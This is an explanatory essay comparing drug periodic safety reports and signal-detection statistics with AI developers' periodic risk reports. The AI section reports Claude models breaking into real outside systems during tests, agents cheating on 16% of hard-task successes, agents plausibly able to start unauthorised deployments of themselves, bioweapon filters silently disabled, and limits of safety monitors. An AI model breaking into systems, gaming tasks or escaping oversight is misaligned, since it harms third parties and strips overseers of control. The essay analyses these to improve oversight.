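It is harder to establish how many new signals originate in periodic reports. Ebbers and colleagues cite their earlier study of biological medicines, in which evaluations of these reports contributed to 38% of regulatory actions after approval. They also cite a 2010 study by Alvarez and others, which found that 64% of a selection of adverse reactions were first detected through periodic reports. Alvarez and others chose their sample to test statistical methods for finding signals, so it may not represent signals in general.

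In more recent European figures, about 85% of the 60 confirmed signals that the PRAC assessed in 2025 had EudraVigilance data in their evidence base, according to the European Medicines Agency. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a periodic report is largely a compilation of evidence from elsewhere. For example, a doctor's report of jaundice can sit in EudraVigilance, appear in the maker's next periodic report and support a signal there, so a researcher could credit either source. A signal with EudraVigilance data in its evidence may also have begun elsewhere.

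Citeline, a publisher of pharmaceutical news, reported on a study of routine signal work in the PRAC's first six years, from 2012. The study found that the system had assessed 26,000 potential signals and the committee had issued 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes. That is roughly one label change for every 110 potential signals, compared with one for every 15 new concerns in the periodic reports that Ebbers and colleagues followed. The comparison favours the periodic reports because many potential signals are raw hits from a database search, whereas an assessor or a company had already judged each of the 106 concerns worth pursuing.

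### Paperwork or cumulative review

Every product in the Ebbers study had to have a periodic report, so there was no comparison group. Regulators might have learned of the same harms from expedited reports, trials or their own database searches. Anywhere from zero to 39% of the reports could have led to a label change that would not otherwise have happened. A label change is also an uncertain measure of benefit to patients, since doctors may not read the new warning or act on it.

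Ebbers and colleagues studied only European assessments of biological medicines, whose side effects differ from those of conventional drugs. The reports also followed the older format, which had no formal evaluation of benefits. The result that no assessment found a change in the overall balance of benefits and risks is therefore weaker evidence about the current report.

Outsiders still cannot easily repeat the work. For substances that only national agencies have approved, the EMA publishes the outcomes of joint assessments that change the terms of approval, according to HMA, the network of Europe's national medicines agencies. Researchers can therefore count the reports that led to such changes more easily than those that did not.

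Critics who call the reports costly paperwork have a good case for old drugs. Ebbers and colleagues give no figure but say that companies and regulators spend significant resources on the reports. Companies used to fill hundreds of pages with case lists, though regulators already had many of those cases in their databases. Requests for monitoring also accumulated, with 34 concerns under close watch for one product, and regulators rarely dropped a concern. European regulators have since accepted much of this criticism. They have exempted most generics, lengthened the reporting intervals for old substances and moved the case lists out of the reports.

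Defenders reply that nothing else forces a company to review everything it knows on a fixed date. An expedited report describes one case, and a database search covers spontaneous reports but not the company's trials or its estimate of how many people took the drug. In a periodic report, the company has to combine all of this and state a conclusion that a regulator can check. In the Ebbers study, these checks found missing information or problems of presentation or quality in two-thirds of the reports. Defenders have the stronger argument for drugs in their first ten years, where almost half the reports led to a label change, although nobody has measured how many of those changes would not have happened without the report.

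A regulator could measure what periodic reports add by lengthening the reporting interval for a random half of its older substances and comparing the safety actions that followed in each half. The EU had more than a thousand deferred substances to reschedule after 2022, enough for such a trial, but it assigned their dates by predicted risk and available capacity.

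## The first periodic safety reports on AI models

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published a company-wide Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. These reports are the closest counterparts so far to periodic drug safety reports. The company writes them on a schedule, covers everything up to a set date, and has to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. No regulator asked for them in this form, and none approves them.

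The first periodic safety reports on AI models cover far fewer harms than drug safety reports do. The maker of an arthritis drug has to tabulate headaches as well as liver failure. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess only catastrophic risk, which the company defines as dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A Risk Report would not cover a model that kept recommending the wrong painkiller to people with kidney disease. Anthropic handles lesser harms through its usage policy and separate research.

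The format grew out of a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that models in use by summer 2025 would act harmfully of their own accord and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged that chance very low but not fully negligible. They also published two reviews of their work, one by Anthropic colleagues and one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

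### The rules Anthropic wrote for itself

The reports are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful of the others would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. Since Anthropic now promises fewer fixed safeguards in advance, outsiders depend more on the reports to learn what it decided and why.

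Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets an interval of three to six months between Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish each report within 30 days after its coverage date, whereas a drug company has at least 70 days after its data lock point to submit a report. Each Risk Report covers every model that the public can use on the coverage date, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. The report assesses the company as a whole, so a new model version does not start a new file with no history.

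For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic has to report the evidence on what its models can do, what safeguards are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. It must also report notable lapses or changes in its safeguards since the last report, and any safety goals it missed. If it began using a powerful model internally between reports, it must assess whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since, which is more than drug regulators ask for.

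Between reports, Anthropic publishes an off-cycle update when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April, between the two reports, and the company corrected it three days later. New capabilities trigger these updates, but an accident alone does not, so they don't serve the same purpose as expedited drug reports.

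Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide what to do about the models. They pass the result to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky.

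Anthropic changed these rules four times between the February and August reports. A drug company cannot revise the international template or the definition of an unacceptable risk while writing its report.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) rated four risks. Most of the analysis covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated two risks "very low but not negligible": sabotage by its own models, and the use of its models by individuals or small groups to make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk that better-resourced teams would develop new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

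The August report ran to 186 pages and covered the period to 15 July, 30 days before publication. It revealed two unreleased models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were already using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software and generate training data. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so the system for reporting on internal models disclosed a product that no release announcement would have covered.

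Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the new name for the sabotage category, to "low". The argument behind that rating splits the danger into three parts: bad behaviour the company knows about, hidden bad behaviour that would show up across many situations, and hidden bad behaviour that appears only in particular ones. For each part,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

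In the August report, Anthropic estimates these terms in words, such as "very unlikely" or "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but does not see how anyone could measure its terms. He also objects that behaviour limited to particular situations may be more dangerous, because a model might behave that way only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

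Anthropic said these arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company chose "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and that senior staff disagreed about the change. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude models had broken into real outside systems during testing. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

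The Next Web describes the higher rating as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence. That seems too generous to the earlier rating. The incidents may reveal little about whether Claude has hidden goals, but they are direct evidence about whether Anthropic would notice harmful behaviour, and Anthropic's argument depends on noticing it. Mowshowitz notes that the company found the break-ins only through a retrospective search, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

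Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that the first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a further set with internet access. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth break-in in that set. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report, had broken into a third party's system. Anthropic did not know this when it called the sabotage risk very low. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

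### Eleven months without filters

The August report also corrected the February one. Anthropic's models have classifiers, which are filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases with screening too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

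A software setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Nothing reached the company's reviewers, so the usual alerts could not have revealed the problem. In February, Anthropic had listed the filters among its safeguards, along with manual vetting of users who were exempt from them, but it had not considered the contractor platforms.

Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the contractors had typed for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

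This is reasonable evidence that nothing terrible happened, but by the rule of three, finding no misuse in 30 transcripts is still consistent with misuse in up to about a tenth of the 378. Human readers would also have missed any harmful conversation that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

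Anthropic found and fixed this problem in April, between scheduled reports, and the public learned of it four months later. The company's policy allows this delay, because it generally leaves the disclosure of lapses in safeguards to the next Risk Report. As with drugs, the periodic report was useful for putting the evidence together and revising an earlier judgement, but its slowness makes it a poor way to tell other developers about a fault they may share. Anthropic said it was disclosing its failures partly so that others would check for the same gaps.

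### Who checked the work

The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Since 29 April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any report. Mowshowitz and The Next Web both note that it had not done so when the August report appeared.

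METR had already reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. If it had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field of research.

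The main weakness in Anthropic's argument was a staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* observes that Anthropic's judgement rested primarily on the answers of 16 employees. METR criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse choice of answers, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had said no, the share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 17%, and that assumes the 16 were a random sample. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced researchers altogether.

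Two METR reviews of the August report followed, and they differed in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

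METR had much more access for the other review, including to extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had judged that they had not. It thought Claude was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and acknowledged being less confident than before because its clearest tests no longer showed improvements.

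Anthropic had changed the wording of that threshold on 8 July, a week before the coverage date, to specify that it would not be met if AI tools dramatically sped up research while the overall pace of progress stayed constant. There is a case for this change, since the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress. Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for new biological weapons in May. The old test was whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one is whether it could substitute for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now says that its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new test. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer that crosses its own threshold in a seemingly harmless way to move the threshold. Because of these changes, readers cannot directly compare the February and August judgements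 on either danger.

METR's finding on the threshold came out on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. European drug regulators take up to about 190 days from lock point to recommendation, so METR was faster. But a drug company can only comment on the regulators' assessment, while Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right, which gave partial protection.

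Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the misalignment section, a check that no drug maker could copy. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. After 24 minutes the model returned a review that called the section largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review's criticisms were that some test material had leaked into training data and that Anthropic had redacted an incident the review counted among the most informative. The company published these criticisms and called them fair. Such a review can give human investigators useful leads, but it provides weak assurance, because a model that was hiding its aims would be an unreliable judge of a report on whether it was hiding them.

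### Reports to governments, and one report on four companies

Law now requires some scheduled reporting, though most of it is not public. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each of their riskiest models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold.

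For its most capable models, a provider must update the Model Report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as another that it has fully assessed. A provider that releases stronger models every few weeks might use the second exception repeatedly, although each new model would need its own report. Certain events also require an update, including a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must update the report before releasing the change. These rules are stricter than Anthropic's policy, under which an incident alone does not require an update.

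California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to report on their internal use of those models. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months unless they name another reasonable schedule. The law does not specify what a summary must contain. The summaries would show regulators more about internal use, which release-based reporting misses, but outsiders cannot judge their quality because the law exempts them from public records requests.

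METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) instead proposed assessing each company periodically and combining the results into public assessments of the whole industry. The first, the *Frontier Risk Report*, appeared on 19 May 2026 and examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. According to METR's description, quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, could read their written reasoning, and gave each company a private report, after which the companies approved what non-public evidence it could use.

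URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, gives the main results. METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misaligned behaviour and concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves, though not one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of bad behaviour, but only in artificial scenarios. Agents cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks. The report left out the subtler ways AI agents might weaken human control.

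This design resembles Europe's joint assessment of all the makers of one drug substance, except that the companies take part voluntarily and METR has no legal power to compel them.

### Field by field

| Field | Drug periodic report | Anthropic's Risk Report | EU Model Report | SB 53 summary | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure figures | Estimated patients, by age, dose and region where possible | No count required; August gave one for the filter gap | Description of the model's use | Not specified | Internal use at four companies over one month |
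| Case counts | Interval and running totals | Not required; details of incidents in separate posts | Serious incidents reported separately | Not specified | 44 incidents |
| List of open signals | Table with date, source, evidence and status | No table; plans for monitoring each danger | Conditions that would undermine the safety case | Not specified | None |
| Benefit evidence | Trials and later studies, by approved use | Argument about the company as a whole | Not required | Not required | None |
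| Who writes | The maker | Anthropic | The provider | The developer | METR |
| Who judges | Regulators | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outsiders comment | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives it | METR |
| What follows | New warnings, restriction, suspension or withdrawal | Whatever Anthropic decides | Questions, required safeguards or limits on sale | Fines for failing to report | Nothing binding |
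| Who can read it | Regulators; the public sees some outcomes | Everyone, with redactions | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | State officials | Everyone |

The AI reports do better on the last row of the table. Anyone can read Anthropic's reports and compare one with the next, whereas Ebbers and colleagues needed a regulator's confidential files to study drug reports.

The missing exposure figures matter because the rate of break-ins depends on the denominator. Three break-ins in the first 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched would be a rate of about 1 in 47,000. Four in the 481 million transcripts of the wider search would be 1 in 120 million. The right denominator is probably the number of test runs in which a model had both hacking tools and a live connection, but readers cannot work it out from the published figures. A drug company would have to explain its choice of denominator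 and keep to it. In February Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about how others used its models than about how its own staff used them.

Anthropic could easily adopt the drug report's table of signals. The filter gap would have a row listing the date of discovery, the source and the evidence, marked "closed". The suspicion that similar gaps exist would have its own row, marked "open", and the next report would have to address it. Someone tracking the break-ins now has to piece together a July announcement, the August report, a September post, and an account by Britain's AI Security Institute of a separate incident in its own tests.

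The reports are weakest on benefits. In February Anthropic argued that continuing to develop AI kept it in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the public. A drug assessor would not be persuaded by a company that defended a medicine by arguing that the company's survival was good for medicine. The *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which Anthropic plans to publish annually, gives more concrete examples. It reports that the WHO's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day, and that programmers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. Like case reports of patients who recovered, these examples show that a benefit is possible, but the company chose them, and without a comparison group they cannot show the size of the benefit.

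### What two reports from one company can show

The two reports show that a company can write such a document on schedule, publish embarrassing facts in it and lower the marks it gives itself. Before August, a sceptic could reasonably have predicted that a company would never lower its own marks.

The reports also give a rough idea of how reliable a self-assigned rating is. Within nine months of the first report, Anthropic had corrected one of its four February ratings, METR had found the evidence for another inadequate, and Anthropic had discovered a break-in by an early version of the model assessed in a third. No catastrophe followed, so it may be that none of the ratings was badly wrong. But a rating of "very low" reflected only what the company had thought to check.

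The reports cannot establish whether they made anyone safer. The searches that found the filter gap and the break-ins might have happened anyway, and there is no comparable company that went without reports over the same months. Anthropic also volunteered, so its record is weak evidence of how a reluctant company would fill in the same form.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a third report by early December 2026. Under its own schedule, the report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic has told readers that other gaps like the one in its filters were now more likely, so it will have to explain in that report how it looked for them and what it found.

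## Finding signals in spontaneous reports: the statistics and how they were tested

Periodic reports, on drugs or on AI models, mostly assemble evidence that somebody has already noticed. Drug regulators often notice a harm earlier, in spontaneous reports. They receive far too many of these to read individually, so they use software to pick out the drug-harm combinations that deserve attention. A large database of AI incidents would need something similar.

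The main method is disproportionality analysis, which compares how often a harm appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports about all the others. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to the 1970s and its routine use to the late 1990s. The method needs only the reports. Regulators can also divide the number of reports by an estimate of how many people took the drug, but the two figures come from different sources, and combining them adds errors.

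### From four counts to a ratio

A hypothetical database holds 201,000 reports. The arthritis drug from the earlier example appears in 1,000 of them, and 20 of those list jaundice. The remaining 200,000 reports concern other drugs, and 1,000 of those list jaundice. Sorting the reports by drug and by whether they list jaundice gives four groups, which statisticians label a, b, c and d.

| | Reports that name jaundice | Reports that do not | All reports |
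|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of the drug's reports that name the reaction by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (20 ÷ 980) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 199,000) ≈ 4.1

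The two figures are close because jaundice is rare in both rows. If half of the drug's reports named a reaction and a quarter of the other reports did, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR 3. EudraVigilance uses the ROR, and Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021) calculate it from the same four groups in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number that would name both the drug and jaundice if the two had no connection. Jaundice appears in 1,020 of the 201,000 reports and the drug in 1,000, so

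expected reports = 1,000 × 1,020 ÷ 201,000 ≈ 5.1

The IC adds half a report to the observed and expected counts, divides one by the other and takes the logarithm to base 2:

IC = log₂[(20 + 0.5) ÷ (5.1 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.9

An IC of 0 means that the database holds as many reports as expected, and each additional point means twice as many. After the adjustment, the drug has about 3.7 times the expected number of jaundice reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed the measure for VigiBase, according to Oracle's *Information Component computations*.

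Adding the half-reports hardly changes a result based on 20 cases, but it greatly changes one based on only one or two. If a database holds one report of a combination and the expected number is 0.01, the raw ratio is 100. Adding half a report to each figure reduces the ratio to 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.9. A thousand reports against an expected 10 also give a raw ratio of 100, but the adjusted ratio is about 95.

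Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is a Bayesian method that starts from the prior assumption that the drug and the reaction are unrelated, then uses the data to revise it. A few reports are too little evidence to move the result far from that assumption. The ROR lacks this protection. According to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025), a few extra reports of a rare event can inflate it enough to cause a false alarm.

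The fourth common statistic, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), also shrinks ratios based on small counts, but it uses the whole database to estimate how strongly to shrink them. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, says that it and the FDA use the EBGM and that the Netherlands uses the ROR.

### When a ratio becomes a flag

Each statistic has an uncertainty range, and most rules use the lower end of that range instead of the central figure. The lower end drops when there are few reports, so a drug-event combination needs either a high ratio or many reports to pass. *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility* (2026), a study of hair-loss drugs, applied the usual thresholds for all four statistics and required at least three reports.

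| Statistic | Arthritis drug and jaundice | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.0; chi-squared above 40 | PRR of at least 2 and chi-squared of at least 4 |
| ROR | 4.1; 95% range 2.6 to 6.4 | Lower end above 1 |
| IC | 1.9; lower end a little above 1 | Lower end above 0 |
| EBGM | Requires the whole database | Lower end above 2 |

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from what chance would produce. The invented drug passes every test that its four counts allow.

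The European database has a simpler rule. According to *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016), a presentation by an EMA analyst, the lower end of the ROR's confidence interval must be above 1. There must also be at least three reports for medicines under additional monitoring, which are mostly new, and at least five for other medicines.

Regulators call the result a signal of disproportionate reporting, which is not yet a signal in the full sense. Chance alone would produce many of these flags. If software tested 100,000 unrelated combinations and 2.5% had a lower end above the threshold by luck, reviewers would receive 2,500 false alarms.

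### A ratio of reports, not of risks

Spontaneous reports contain no reliable count of the people exposed to a drug, as Hammad and colleagues point out, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The same four counts could have come from ten thousand people taking the arthritis drug or from ten million. A PRR of 4 therefore does not mean that the drug makes jaundice four times as likely.

The ratio can also change when the risk does not. Suppose the risk of jaundice stays the same, but doctors grow tired of reporting the drug's well-known headaches, and the reports that do not name jaundice fall from 980 to 480. Jaundice now makes up 4% of the drug's reports instead of 2%, and the PRR doubles to 8.

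EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites research that found a correlation, across many drugs, between disproportionality statistics and the relative risks measured in epidemiological studies. For that reason it warns against setting the threshold for the lower end of the confidence interval above 1, which could hide reactions whose risk is only modestly higher. But this correlation does not make the ratio for one drug an estimate of its risk, and Fusaroli and colleagues hold that even careful adjustment cannot make it one.

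### Testing the rules against known reactions

Researchers test a screening rule by running it over old reports and comparing its flags with a list of accepted reactions, called a reference set. Sensitivity is the share of those reactions that the rule flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that match a reaction on the list. A good rule also flags reactions early.

In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues at the EMA measured how early a simple statistical rule would have flagged adverse reactions. The same study supplied the estimate of how many reactions periodic reports detect first. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 191 products gained 532 new adverse reactions in their official prescribing information, of which 405 were medically important. The researchers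 compared the date when the rule would have flagged each reaction with the date when regulators raised it. The rule required three reports and a PRR whose confidence interval had a lower end above 1.

The method would have flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before the existing methods did. It would have flagged 79 (20%) later than they did and missed 109 (27%) throughout the study period. It would have produced 1,561 flags that needed assessment, or 7.2 for each reaction caught early.

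The gain is large, but the figure of 2.45 years covers only the reactions that the statistics flagged before existing methods did. If the other 188 count as no gain, the average over all 405 is about 1.3 years. An earlier flag also might not have led to an earlier decision. An assessor in 2004 might have looked at three poorly documented cases and put the matter aside, whereas the assessors who eventually acted had more evidence. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that regulators should use the statistics alongside their existing methods, not in place of them.

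PROTECT, a European research consortium that included regulators and drug companies, published a broader comparison in 2015. It tested 15 detection rules, built from five statistics, on 220 products across seven databases. Four of the databases belonged to companies, one was national and two were international. The researchers recalculated the flags monthly. Performance varied between databases, and no rule was best in all of them.

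The choice of statistic hardly mattered. In Candore's chart of the averages, no rule achieved both high sensitivity and high precision, and moving the thresholds changed the results far more than switching formulas. With suitable thresholds, the ROR could approximate every other method. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, organisations could therefore pick a statistic for its convenience and then set the threshold by balancing early detection against workload.

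The EMA measured this trade-off in tests on EudraVigilance, using all the reactions listed in its product information as the reference set.

| What triggers a review | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ROR rule with at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| ROR rule with at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| A report of a designated medical event | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| A fatal report of an important medical event | 40.9% | 5.4% |

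For every 1,000 known reactions, the three-report rule would detect 406 and raise about 3,690 flags, while the five-report rule would detect 356 and raise about 2,330. The stricter rule misses 50 more reactions but avoids about 1,360 reviews. Whether it is the better choice depends on how serious the missed reactions are and what reviewers would do with the time saved.

Designated medical events are conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. According to EMA's *Signal management*, assessors give reports of them special attention regardless of the statistical results. Among combinations that the ROR had not flagged, the list of these events identified about 16% of known reactions, with a precision of about 14%.

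Even the looser ROR rule flagged only about four in ten known reactions, while Alvarez's rule eventually flagged almost three-quarters. Differences between the reference sets probably explain most of this gap. Alvarez and colleagues looked at important reactions that regulators had newly recognised, in some cases presumably because reports had accumulated. The later reference set covered every reaction listed in the product information, including common complaints that companies had already found in trials and that few doctors would bother to report.

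The precision figures have a similar weakness. A flag for a reaction that has been on the label for a decade counts as a success, even though regulators already know about the reaction. A flag that counts as false may be a real reaction that nobody has recognised yet. When the EMA compared its new mixture of statistical and clinical rules with its previous method, the number of highlighted combinations fell from 134,396 to 74,707 and the number of validated signals rose from three to seven. The new method therefore produced about one validated signal for every 10,700 highlighted combinations, though seven is a small number on which to judge it.

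EMA's guideline accordingly treats these figures as a way to compare rules within one database at one time. Under the guideline, every organisation should test its system on its own data and repeat the test as the database changes. Precision also declines the longer a drug has been on the market. Hammad and colleagues attribute this to the growing number and variety of reports, from patients unlike those who first took the drug. The agency therefore requires more reports before it flags a combination involving an older medicine.

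Splitting the data is more contentious. The EMA's guideline reports that, in large international databases, calculating the statistics separately by age group or region improved both sensitivity and precision. Candore adds that the improvement is smaller when the rule already requires five reports. Hammad and colleagues, who all work for the drug company Takeda, object that smaller groups give unstable ratios and that an apparent difference between men and women may reflect only who goes to the doctor. The EMA has the better evidence on first-pass screening because it measured the results against known reactions. Hammad and colleagues have a strong case against papers that present a subgroup's ratio as a finding about patients.

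### Publicity, masking, duplicates and illness

A reference set can show how often a rule fails but not why. Fusaroli and colleagues illustrated the causes by reproducing known errors in almost 40 million VigiBase reports, giving the observed and expected numbers for each.

Publicity about a suspected harm can lead to more reports of it. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism after the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, compared with 0.03 expected. The raw ratio was more than 30, but the IC's range of uncertainty included zero, so the rule did not flag it. In 1999 the count was 42, compared with 0.4 expected. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, had claimed that the vaccine caused autism, and news coverage had spread the claim. Reports of autism after other vaccines rose as well. No formula based on counts could have distinguished this from a genuine harm, though the date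 of the jump was a strong clue.

Heavy reporting on one product can hide a harm caused by another. Suppose lawsuits over a different drug add 4,000 jaundice reports to the invented database. The share of reports naming jaundice among drugs other than the arthritis drug rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The arthritis drug's PRR then drops from 4.0 to 0.8, and the drug is no longer flagged, although nothing about it has changed.

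This effect, called masking, seems to have delayed a flag for rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, as a possible harm of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. With statin reports included, venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed them, it stood out in 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected. The full data for 2003 had 15 reports against 23 expected, so venlafaxine looked safer than average.

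The patient, the doctor and the drug's maker may all report the same case, each with slightly different details. EMA (2017) cites a study of 141 American reports of low platelet counts in people who took quinine, of which about 28 (20%) were duplicates. If four of the arthritis drug's 20 reports were duplicates, removing them would lower its PRR to 3.2, which would still raise a flag. Duplicates matter most for rare reactions, because two patients can meet a three-report minimum if one of them is reported twice.

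Reports can also depend on each other without being duplicates. VigiBase contains 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, where 101 were expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% list the same seven complaints, a combination that appears only six other times in the database. The reports probably came from one lawsuit. After Fusaroli and colleagues removed every report with that combination, 67 remained, where 97 were expected. The EMA leaves litigation reports out of the ROR calculation but keeps them for the later evaluation.

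The illness a drug treats can also produce a misleading signal. In VigiBase, insulin has 167 reports of ischaemic stroke against 114 expected, but, as in the earlier example of heart attacks, diabetes itself raises the risk. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, insulin has 81 reports of stroke against 166 expected. The flag disappears, though this doesn't prove that insulin prevents strokes. Lanadelumab is an extreme case. Doctors prescribe it only for hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder, yet the database has 1,707 reports of that disorder as a suspected reaction, against 0.6 expected, because people entered the disease as if it were a side effect.

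Other drugs cause similar confusion. Hydrochlorothiazide, a drug for high blood pressure, seems to cause coughing, but patients often take it with ACE inhibitors, which do cause coughing. There are 512 reports of coughing with hydrochlorothiazide, compared with 455 expected. Excluding the reports that also mention ACE inhibitors leaves 322, compared with 331 expected.

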